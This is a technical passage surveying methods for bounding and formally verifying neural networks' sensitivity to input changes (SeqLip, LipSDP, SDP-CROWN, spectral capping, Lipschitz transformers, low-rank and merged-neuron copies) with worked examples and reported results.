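The product is exact only if an input can be stretched by the maximum at every layer. This requires the activation function to map each matrix's top output direction onto the next matrix's top input direction. In the small network, W sends its top direction to the first neuron alone, (1, 0), while the second matrix responds most strongly to (0.71, −0.71). Moving along the first singular direction of W changes the output by 2.83 per unit, and moving along the second changes it by 1.41. The best direction combines the two and gives √(8 + 2) = √10.

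These mismatches multiply with depth. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, compared the product of the weight matrices' norms with the norm of the matrices' product when the weights are random. For layers of equal width n and entries of standard deviation s, they estimated that the product of the norms grows by a factor of about 2s√n per layer and the norm of the product by about s√n, so the ratio between them roughly doubles with every layer. This happens because a random matrix can stretch one particular vector by 2s√n but stretches a typical vector by only s√n, and the output of one layer is a typical vector for the next.

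One remedy is to check every activation pattern, as in the table above, but n neurons may have 2ⁿ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. They showed that an exact method could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem known to be NP-hard.

Their algorithm SeqLip uses the SVD to divide the problem into smaller ones. Write the k-th matrix as UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σₖ. SeqLip gives the square root of each middle matrix's Σ to the activation layer before it and the other square root to the layer after it. (The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, which gets all of Σ.) Each activation layer then contributes one factor,

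```
max over s of ‖ √Σₖ₊₁ Vₖ₊₁ᵀ diag(s) Uₖ √Σₖ ‖
```

where s holds one slope between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The product of the factors is a sound bound on L if the maximisation is exact. For ReLU layers with up to about 20 neurons, a computer can try every pattern.

When each matrix's largest singular value is much larger than the rest, each factor depends mostly on how well the activation layer can align the top output direction u of one matrix with the top input direction v of the next. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A ReLU layer can improve their alignment by switching off the neurons where u and v have opposite signs, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that, for random directions, the best alignment it can reach tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32 as the dimension grows. With five matrices and four activation layers, SeqLip could then be π⁴ ≈ 97 times tighter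 than the product of the largest singular values.

Real networks fall short of this because the other singular values matter too. If r and r′ are the ratios of the second to the first singular value in two neighbouring matrices, and a is the best alignment, the theorem bounds the saving at that layer by the factor

```
√( (1 − r − r′)a² + r + r′ + rr′ )
```

With a = 1/π, the factor is 0.54 when both ratios are 0.1, but it exceeds 1 when both are 0.5, so the theorem guarantees no improvement in that case. SeqLip therefore improves the bound more when singular values fall off quickly. The plain product uses only the largest singular value of each matrix, so it is the same for a rank-one matrix and a full-rank matrix with equal spectral norms.

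Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search can find a slope close to the true maximum:

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip removes most of the excess at ten layers, but its estimate is still more than a hundred times too high. On the MNIST network, it estimated 820,000 instead of 4.5 million, while the steepest slope found was 108. On AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, it estimated 5.45 million instead of 36.2 million. The figures for these larger networks are not sound bounds, because the researchers kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and searched for the worst slopes by gradient ascent, which can miss them.

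### Semidefinite bounds

SeqLip treats each activation layer separately, while Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP handles all the layers together and replaces the list of activation patterns with one inequality per neuron. If the value entering a ReLU changes by p, the value leaving it changes by some q between 0 and p, so q(p − q) is never negative. LipSDP looks for a weighted sum of these inequalities that implies the desired bound.

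The small network shows how this works. Let d be the difference between two inputs, p₁ and p₂ the resulting changes before the ReLUs, and q₁ and q₂ the changes after them. The output changes by q₁ − q₂. Since p₁ = 2d₁ + 2d₂ and p₂ = d₁ − d₂, the squared length of d is p₁²/8 + p₂²/2, and one can check by expanding both sides that

```
10|d|² − (q₁ − q₂)² =  2.5 q₁(p₁ − q₁) + 10 q₂(p₂ − q₂)
                     + 1.25(p₁ − q₁)² + 5(p₂ − q₂)²
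                     + (0.5q₁ + 2q₂)²
```

The first two terms on the right can't be negative because of the ReLU inequalities, and the others can't be negative because they are squares. So the output never moves by more than √10 times |d|, and √10 is the true constant. The proof covers every activation pattern without having to list them.

Finding the weights 2.5 and 10 is the hard part. It means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently, a quadratic expression must never be negative. Standard solvers can find the best weights. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight per neuron, as here. LipSDP-Layer needs less computation because it uses one weight per layer, and its best bound for the small network is about 3.50.

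Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds inequalities for pairs of neurons and was described as the most accurate. The lemma behind it is false. If the values entering two ReLUs change from (0, −2) to (1, −1), both inputs rise by 1, while the outputs rise by 1 and 0. The lemma requires q(p − q) ≥ 0, where p is now the difference between the two input changes and q is the difference between the two output changes. Here p = 0 and q = 1, so the product is −1. Bounds from this version may therefore be too low, but the versions with one weight per neuron or per layer are sound.

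On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Its bounds were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which the paper calls a lower bound on L and takes to be near the true value. For ReLU networks, this norm isn't always a lower bound. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so L = 1, but multiplying its matrices gives 2, which would be correct only if both neurons were active at once. LipSDP can never go below the product's norm, because its inequalities also allow an activation function that leaves every value unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP is close to the best possible for a method that uses only the slopes of the activation functions, but the true Lipschitz constants could be lower.

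LipSDP's running time grows quickly with network size. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes on one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by cutting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the product's looseness. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) explain in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* that each step of a classical solver for such programs takes time proportional to at least the cube of the matrix size, and that most general-purpose solvers run into difficulty on an ordinary computer once that size exceeds a few hundred.

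Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of the large matrix in LipSDP is zeros. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses these zeros to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms. LipSDP remains a standard reference point, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers it under convex relaxation.

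### Verifying one input at a time

A global Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, but a certificate for one image depends only on the network's behaviour in a small ball around that image. Many neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the ball, and a local method can use this to tighten the bound.

The dominant local method is linear bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range of values it can receive and carries the resulting linear bounds through the network. It works well when each pixel may vary independently within a fixed range, so that the allowed inputs form a box. It does much worse when the limit applies to the ordinary (l2) distance, so that the allowed inputs form a ball, because it then builds its lines for the smallest box that contains the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre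 as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times as far for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of these lines and uses a semidefinite calculation to choose a better constant term for the ball. For example, the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a minimum of −1.41 on the ball of radius 1 around zero. Bound propagation gives the lower bound −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, which holds on the whole box and falls to −1.71 on the ball. On the ball alone, a constant term of −0.71 is enough, which raises the lower bound to the exact minimum of −1.41. In this setting, the improvement in the constant term can be as large as √n for a layer with n neurons. The method needs one extra parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite treatment needs about n².

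Chiu and colleagues tested verifiers on 200 images per network. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It cannot exceed the share that the network still classifies correctly under an actual attack.

| Network (radius) | Survives attack | Product of norms | LipSDP | Bound propagation (α-CROWN) | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
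| MNIST, fully connected (1.0) | 54% | 29% | 30.5% | 1.5% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional (0.3) | 84.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional (0.03) | 72.5% | 47.5% | too slow | 2.5% | 63.5% |

The largest network, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on this network, while the product of norms took 1.2 seconds in total. The product of norms beat every bound-propagation method in the comparison by a wide margin, including those that split neurons into cases.

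These results overstate how well the product works, because the researchers had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds. Without that retraining, its radii would probably have been as useless as those for the networks of Scaman and Virmaux. SDP-CROWN isn't always the most accurate verifier. On the fully connected MNIST network, a slower method that adds cutting planes to bound propagation verified 41% of images, and a full semidefinite method verified 53%, almost all of those that survived attack. The full method took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

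### Training networks with small singular values

Since the product depends only on the largest singular value of each matrix, one can keep it small by limiting those values during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared several ways of doing so. If a matrix has singular values 3, 2 and 0.5 and the limit is 1, the main methods act as follows:

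| Method | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (a 10% step) | Shrinks every value by the same proportion | 2.7, 1.8, 0.45 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides every value by the largest | 1, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Spectral capping | Lowers only the values above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | Lowers only the largest value | 1, 2, 0.5 |
| Stiefel projection | Pushes every value towards 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

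The hammer can leave another singular value above the limit. Capping enforces the limit on all of them without changing the smaller ones, but computing an SVD after every training step would be slow. Newhouse and colleagues therefore approximate the cap with polynomials, which don't require an SVD. The product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. Subtracting 0.05·WWᵀW from W therefore reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.6 and one of 0.5 to 0.494.

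The choice of optimiser also affects how large the singular values can grow. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay first shrinks a matrix of spectral norm w by a factor of 1 − λη, the updated matrix has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η, so a norm that starts below 1/λ never exceeds 1/λ. The common optimiser AdamW has no such limit on its updates. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon consistently reached both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound.

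In one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate, training with Muon and capping gave a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for AdamW with weight decay. Both bounds use the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries as its size, so the certificate formula doesn't apply to them directly. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they convert to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. At a margin of 1, the certified radius would be 0.82 for the Muon network and 0.0016 for the AdamW network.

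Lowering the bound L does not enlarge the certified radii if the margins shrink in the same proportion. For example, dividing all scores by 100 divides both L and the margins by 100, so every certified radius stays the same. The constrained network was less confident on unmodified images, so its real advantage is probably smaller than the ratio of the two bounds suggests. However, it was also more accurate under actual attacks, which rescaling alone would not achieve.

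### Why attention has no finite constant

The product bound applies only if every component has a finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention doesn't have one.

Their argument is easiest to follow with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and a head that scores each pair of tokens by their product. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so its attention weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. If that token moves slightly above 0, its score for s rises and its score for −s falls, both in proportion to s, so the weights shift towards s. The values being averaged are also proportional to s, so the output changes at a rate that grows with s². The exact rate at 0 is the variance of the three tokens plus one third, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s =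 100. Because s can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds the rate for all inputs.

The constant is finite if the inputs are bounded, but it can still be very large. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both the sequence length and the size of the inputs. Transformers usually normalise the vectors that enter attention, which limits their size. But normalisation divides each vector by its own spread, so it greatly magnifies small changes when that spread is close to zero.

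Another option is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. The resulting attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices are the same, and the bound on that constant grows roughly as √N log N for N tokens. *LipsFormer* (2023) argues that sharing the matrices hurts performance and instead uses the cosine of the angle between query and key, with a small number added to prevent division by zero.

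The residual stream poses a separate problem because adding a layer's output to its input can double distances even if the layer's own constant is 1. Twenty-four such layers could give a constant of 2²⁴, about 17 million. *LipsFormer* multiplies each of N layers' outputs by 1/N, which keeps the total below e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any layer. This bound is about 2.7 when κ = 1 but about 22,000 when κ = 10.

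### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues combined these ideas in a 145-million-parameter transformer trained on internet text. Each layer outputs a weighted average of its input and its new result instead of their sum. Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d, which keeps its constant at or below 1 as long as no token's vector has an RMS above 1. They removed layer normalisation and capped the norms of all weights after every training step. To calculate the bound, they work out how large activations can become at each layer, use those limits to bound attention, and then combine the layers' constants.

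| Model | Limit on each matrix's norm | Certified constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Approximate capping | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model matches the baseline when trained on four times as much text, but its bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a margin of 10 between the top two logits, the bound would certify only changes of up to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶ in the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), which is far smaller than the computer's rounding errors.

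Even the constant of 10 gives a weak guarantee, because it bounds only the RMS change in the logits over the whole vocabulary. If every embedding moves by 0.01, which is 1% of the maximum norm, the RMS logit change is at most 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that bound still allows a single logit to change by 0.1 × √50,000 ≈ 22, which is more than enough to change the prediction. Editing a prompt replaces whole tokens, which usually moves the embeddings by much more than 1%.

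The researchers had more success at a small scale. A two-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2. It also had a lower loss than a well-known baseline, although the researchers caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The true Lipschitz constants of the large models are probably far below the certified ones. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a certified constant of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so ordinary text stays far below the worst case the bound allows. But small activations don't prove that the model is insensitive to small changes, even on that text, and an attacker can choose other inputs. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work. They suggest that progress may require a different architecture, or something other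 than a global Lipschitz bound.

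## Can a low-rank copy be verified in place of the network?

Lipschitz bounds apply to the original network directly. Another approach is to build a simpler copy, prove the property of the copy, and show that the original stays close enough for the proof to carry over. With the SVD, this takes three steps:

1. Replace one or more weight matrices by their rank-k approximations.
2. Prove that the copy meets the specification with room to spare for every input in the set.
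3. Bound the distance between the two networks' outputs over the same set, and check that it is smaller than the spare room.

Suppose the low-rank copy's output is always at least 2 and the original's output never differs from it by more than 0.5. Then the original's output is always at least 1.5. For a classifier, if the two networks' output vectors are never more than e apart in Euclidean distance, the copy's top score must exceed every other score by more than √2·e on every input to guarantee that the original predicts the same class. The Lipschitz certificate uses the same √2 factor.

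An input that makes the low-rank copy violate the specification may not do the same to the original network, so the prover has to run the original on that input. If the original also violates the specification, the network does not meet it. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the prover can keep more singular terms in the copy and try again.

### Bounding the distance to the copy

Let layer l of the original compute hₗ = φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where φ is ReLU or another function that never stretches distances. The copy uses W′ₗ instead of Wₗ and produces h′ₗ. Before φ, the two differ by

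```
Wₗhₗ₋₁ − W′ₗh′ₗ₋₁ = Wₗ(hₗ₋₁ − h′ₗ₋₁) + (Wₗ − W′ₗ)h′ₗ₋₁
```

The first term on the right is the error from earlier layers after it passes through Wₗ. The second is the new error from truncating this layer. Write eₗ for a bound on the distance between hₗ and h′ₗ, and Bₗ for a bound on the length of h′ₗ. Then e₀ = 0, because both networks receive the same input, and one can take

```
eₗ = ‖Wₗ‖ eₗ₋₁ + ‖Wₗ − W′ₗ‖ Bₗ₋₁
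```

If W′ₗ is the SVD of Wₗ truncated to rank k, then ‖Wₗ − W′ₗ‖ is the (k+1)-th singular value of Wₗ. Only the copy's activations need a bound B, and a proof about the copy usually has to bound them anyway. A computer can't calculate the exact truncation without rounding, but any nearby low-rank matrix works if the prover has a sound bound on ‖Wₗ − W′ₗ‖, such as the Frobenius norm of the difference.

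In the small network from earlier, dropping the second singular term of W leaves the copy f′(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂). The error term has spectral norm 1.41, so e₁ = 1.41‖x‖. The second matrix, (1, −1), is unchanged and has norm 1.41, so e₂ = 1.41 · 1.41‖x‖ = 2‖x‖. The true difference is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 1.41‖x‖. The recursive bound is larger because, like the product of spectral norms, it allows for the worst alignment between layers, whereas the error here only affects the second neuron.

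This looseness grows with depth. Suppose a network has ten layers without constant vectors, each matrix has spectral norm 2, and truncation leaves an error term of 1% of that norm in every layer. The recursion then gives an error bound of 10 × 0.01 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 102 times the length of the input. For an input of length 1, the copy's top two scores would have to differ by about 145.

For local robustness, another problem is that this truncation bound doesn't shrink with the radius of the input set, as a Lipschitz bound does. It depends on the full length of the activations. The prover can fix this by replacing each dropped term with its value at the centre of the set instead of with zero. If c is the activation at the centre, this means adding the constant (Wₗ − W′ₗ)c to the copy's layer. Bₗ₋₁ then only needs to bound how far the copy's activations move from c.

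When both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the copy's output is at least 2. The longest input vector in this square has length 2.12, so the plain recursion allows a difference of 4.24 and guarantees only that f ≥ −2.24. Centring at (1, 1), where the dropped term happens to be zero, gives a tighter bound because no input is more than 0.71 from that point. The difference is then at most 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41, so f ≥ 0.59. This is enough to prove f ≥ 0.5, although plain interval arithmetic gives the stronger bound f ≥ 1.

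### What low rank saves

Low rank reduces the work of verification most clearly in the first layer. If W′₁ has rank r, the copy's output depends only on r numbers, the input's dot products with the r right singular vectors. Many verifiers split the input set into smaller pieces because their bounds are tighter on them. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. With r = 3, cutting each of the three ranges into ten parts gives only 1,000. But an error in the first layer passes through all the later ones, so the dropped singular values have to be very small.

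A low-rank approximation also reduces the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying a vector by a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes about 2.4 million multiplications, while using a rank-100 approximation stored as two factors takes 384,000.

Truncating a hidden layer doesn't remove any of its ReLUs, however, so a complete solver may have to check just as many cases. In a layer of 256 neurons whose weight matrix has rank one, all the neurons depend on the same number t, but each has its own bias and can switch on at a different value of t. Each of the 256 could therefore be either active or inactive, depending on the input.

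Far fewer combinations can occur than the 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ for unrestricted neurons. With 256 different switching points on a line, only 257 combinations are possible, and a rank-three layer has at most about 2.8 million. This helps a solver only if it rules out the impossible combinations early. If it bounds every neuron separately, it ignores that they all depend on t.

Experiments with pruning suggest that removing neurons helps verification more than simplifying matrices does. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then pruned them by deleting neurons or by setting individual weights to zero. Without pruning, complete tools mostly failed to finish within ten minutes of processor time on a network with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Deleting neurons helped every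 tool they tried, and with some settings a tool could verify every instance. Zeroing weights helped only in small networks and when it removed a very large share of the weights, such as 90%. They didn't test low-rank matrices, which resemble zeroed weights in that they leave the neurons in place.

### Merging neurons soundly

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, remove neurons in a way that keeps the proof valid for the original. Their method works on one input set at a time:

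1. It uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's output over the set, looking one layer ahead.
2. It groups neurons whose outputs all stay within a tolerance δ of a common value.
3. It deletes those neurons and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's constants, which become intervals.

The reduced network outputs a set of values that always contains the original network's output. If the whole set is safe, so is the original, with no separate distance to calculate. On the square above, the second neuron of the small network ranges from 0 to 1. Deleting it gives ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) plus an interval from −1 to 0, so f ≥ 1. Truncating W produces the same copy, but this bound is better than 0.59 because the method tracks which neuron the error comes from.

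In a ReLU network, a neuron whose input is negative throughout the set always outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the network's output on that set. In general, the method starts with a very small network and enlarges it whenever the proof fails. In the worst case, it ends up verifying the original network.

On fully connected digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons each, the reduction kept 5–15% of the neurons on average, and the reduced networks were still precise enough to verify all the images. Three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs shrank to about 10% of their original size. In both cases, each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For another digit classifier, also merging similar pixels reduced the input from 784 dimensions to 28 on average and cut the running time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

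Small networks with few redundant neurons benefit less. On ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Ladner and Althoff note that an earlier method could shrink these networks to ten neurons in total, but its output sets, though sound, had radii of up to 10¹⁷, which is too large to be informative.

Choosing a tolerance involves the same trade-off. In a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.005, a tolerance of 0.1 kept 24% of the neurons, but only 69% of the images that could be verified with the original network could still be verified. A tolerance of 0.005 kept 42% of the neurons, and all of those images could still be verified.

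The large reductions depend on narrow input sets. Many neurons barely change over a small neighbourhood of one image but may vary a lot between images. A reduced network is valid only for the input set it was built from and subsets of that set, so verifying the network around a thousand images generally takes a thousand reductions. Each reduction is quick and can save more time than it takes, but this approach doesn't produce a single small network that can replace the original for all inputs.

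*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) combines the same merging rule with a more precise description of sets. A zonotope is a box that a linear map has stretched, rotated or flattened. A hybrid zonotope also has on/off variables, so it can exactly describe the bent sets that ReLUs produce. This description grows with the number of neurons, so reduction is especially important here. Their rule removes a neuron when the width of its range, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, falls below a threshold.

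They proved that the resulting set always contains the reachable set. On a CIFAR-10 network, the number of neurons in each layer fell as follows:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32,768 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 512 | 512 |
| Pixel change 0.001 | 2,613 | 251 | 115 | 176 | 56 | 84 |
| Pixel change 0.01 | 2,752 | 513 | 114 | 113 | 51 | 269 |

Overall, about 5–6% of the neurons remain. The paper claims a 90% reduction in each layer, but more than half of the sixth layer's neurons remain at the larger radius. The calculation took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper doesn't report how many CIFAR-10 images were verified, so it is unclear how loose the final sets were.

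A direct comparison with α-CROWN, the bound-propagation method from the previous section, used two digit classifiers and a perturbation that darkens the brightest pixels. At the largest perturbation, the method verified 69.2% of images on the smaller network, compared with 67.9% for α-CROWN, but took three times as long. At the smallest perturbation, the two verified the same share. The reduction makes a computationally demanding method usable, though still slower than α-CROWN.

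Bugs in the verifier are a separate risk. To guard against them, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* to split the result into two proofs that an independent program can check. One shows that the reduced network is safe, and the other shows that its safety implies the safety of the original. They work out the second proof for neuron merging. Other kinds of copy would fit the scheme if they came with a checkable version of the second proof, which the recursion could provide for a low-rank copy. They expect smaller networks to give much shorter proofs, because proofs from the verifier they use grow with the number of case splits. They left the implementation and evaluation to future work.

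### Replacing neurons by combinations of others

Merging only works for neurons that stay nearly constant over the input set. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) removes neurons that vary, if a linear combination of other neurons in the same layer varies the same way. Suppose one neuron's output is always close to 0.5a + 0.25b, where a and b are the outputs of two others, and the next layer multiplies it by 4. One can delete the neuron and add 2 to the next layer's weight on a and 1 to its weight on b.

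To find such combinations, the researchers run a set of inputs through the network and record the activations as a matrix. They then look for a small set of neurons whose activations can approximate all the rest. This is closely related to the SVD. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared error from keeping any k neurons is at least as large as the error from keeping the k largest singular terms of the activation matrix. But a singular direction usually mixes all the neurons, so keeping k directions doesn't remove any of them. Keeping k neurons lets the researchers remove all the others, along with their ReLUs. The error is somewhat larger, and finding the best k neurons is NP-complete, so they use a greedy search or simply keep the neurons whose activations vary most.

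On standard image datasets, replacing each neuron with a combination of others allowed larger reductions than replacing it with a single similar one. Choosing neurons by their activations also worked better than choosing them by their weights.

Chau and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their reduced networks but describe it as "still not very practical", and the small errors they report are measurements. On new data, the error stayed close to or below the error on the data used to build the copy, and they suggest that this could support transferring conclusions to the original network. That would be evidence about similar inputs, but not a proof. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x − 10) and every sampled x is below 5, deleting the neuron causes no measured error, yet at x = 20 the copy is wrong by 10.

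Requiring a proof can severely limit how much a network can be reduced. *DeepAbstract*, an earlier method that clusters neurons by their activations, achieved large reductions without formal guarantees. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80–90% of the neurons remained when formal error bounds were required.

### What compression theorems guarantee

Engineers also use low-rank copies to make networks smaller and faster. They often look for the low-rank matrix that best reproduces a layer's outputs on a sample of inputs, rather than the best approximation to the layer's weight matrix W. Zhang and Saab (2025) proved three theorems about this practice in *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks*.

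The first assumes that the trained layer is a noisy version of a hidden low-rank one. Let X hold the original network's activations on d₁ samples, one per row, and let X̌ hold the activations of the hidden low-rank network. The assumption is

```
XW ≈ X̌M + G
```

where M has rank r and the entries of G are independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The method picks the matrix M̂ of rank at most r that brings X̌M̂ closest to XW, which an SVD can find. With high probability, the mean squared difference between X̌M̂ and X̌M is then at most a constant times

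```
r (d + d₂) σ² / (d₁d₂)
```

plus a term for the approximation in the assumption. Here d and d₂ are the layer's input and output widths. With 100,000 samples, widths of 768 and rank 50, this expression is 0.001σ².

The error in the theorem is the distance from the copy to the hidden low-rank network. The distance to the original network also includes the noise G, whose mean square is about σ² however many samples one uses. To transfer a proof, one needs the distance to the original for every input in the specification, but the theorem gives only an average over the sampled inputs, for one layer at a time.

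The second theorem makes the more realistic assumption that only the outputs X̌M are close to low rank, so M itself can have full rank, but the noise must be bounded. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Its main factor is √(r(d₁ + d₂)/(d₁d₂)), or about 0.26 for the same numbers, and more samples hardly reduce it because it can't fall below √(r/d₂). The third theorem includes ReLU and Gaussian noise and reaches a similar bound with an extra logarithmic factor. Zhang and Saab acknowledge that it doesn't explain why compression methods that account for ReLU tend to work better in practice.

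Their analysis does help explain why truncating every matrix separately works poorly without retraining. The error has the same two parts as in the recursion above, one from the truncated weights and one from the changed inputs, and a method that doesn't use data can do little to control either. A data-driven method can fit each layer to the inputs it will receive in the compressed network, so later layers can partly correct earlier errors.

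This can increase the worst-case error, though. Suppose the inputs to the small network have variance 1 along (0.71, −0.71) and 1/16 along (0.71, 0.71). After multiplication by W, the variances are 2 and 0.5. A data-driven rank-one copy therefore keeps the second singular term and drops the first, which reduces the average squared error from 2 to 0.5 but doubles the spectral norm of the error term from 1.41 to 2.83. The ordinary SVD gives the better copy for a proof that covers inputs in every direction.

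### Deploying the copy

One can avoid the transfer problem by deploying the copy and discarding the original. Guidotti and colleagues did this with networks that they pruned, retrained and then verified. The proof covers the deployed network, so its distance from the original no longer matters. For low-rank networks, one can also train the low-rank factors from the start.

Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues, in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, found that low-rank training can make networks easier to attack. They tracked each matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. In a small digit classifier, this ratio grew moderately during ordinary training but grew far more when low-rank methods trained only 20% as many parameters. They argue that the singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.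 Truncating a trained matrix doesn't raise the ratio, because it removes the smallest singular values and leaves the largest unchanged. Retraining the truncated network could still raise it.

Their remedy, CondLR, pushes the singular values into a narrow band around their root mean square after every training step. If the values are 3 and 1 and their ratio may be at most 1.1, they become about 2.34 and 2.13. The table shows results for the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.006.

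| Training | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 91.0% | 45.9% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.5% |
| CondLR | 50% | 90.9% | 48.8% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 29.9% |
| CondLR | 80% | 90.5% | 40.1% |

CondLR clearly improves on plain low-rank training at both sizes, but it beats the ordinary network only when half the parameters remain. On a second architecture, the half-size CondLR network is slightly more robust than the ordinary network under small perturbations and slightly less robust under the largest.

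These figures come from particular attacks, and the one in the table takes only a single step, so a stronger attack might succeed more often. A low condition number doesn't guarantee robustness either. Doubling all the weights doubles each layer's Lipschitz constant but leaves its condition number unchanged. The condition number also leaves out the directions that a low-rank matrix maps to zero. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, yet moving the input from (0.01, 1) to (0.02, 1), a change of about 1%, doubles the output. A low-rank network trained with CondLR therefore still needs a verifier, and it has as many ReLUs as a full-rank network with the same layers.

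## How was low-rank structure used to prove a transformer's accuracy?

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas most proofs about the reduced networks in the previous section cover only a small region around one input. Gross and colleagues relied partly on a low-rank approximation inside the transformer. They call their proofs compact because knowledge of how the model works makes them much shorter than a proof that checks every input.

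Their test case was the small transformer described earlier, which outputs the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these models from random starting weights, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. On average, the models give the correct output for 99.92% of all sequences.

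### Measuring the length of a proof

A proof that a model's accuracy is at least b has two parts:

- a general argument that a certain program, run on the weights of any model with this design, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy
- a record of running the program on one particular model, which gives b

The general argument is short and applies to every model, so the record makes up nearly all of the proof. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues define a proof as a sound computation of the worst-case error. They define its length as the compute needed to run it, which they estimate in floating-point operations.

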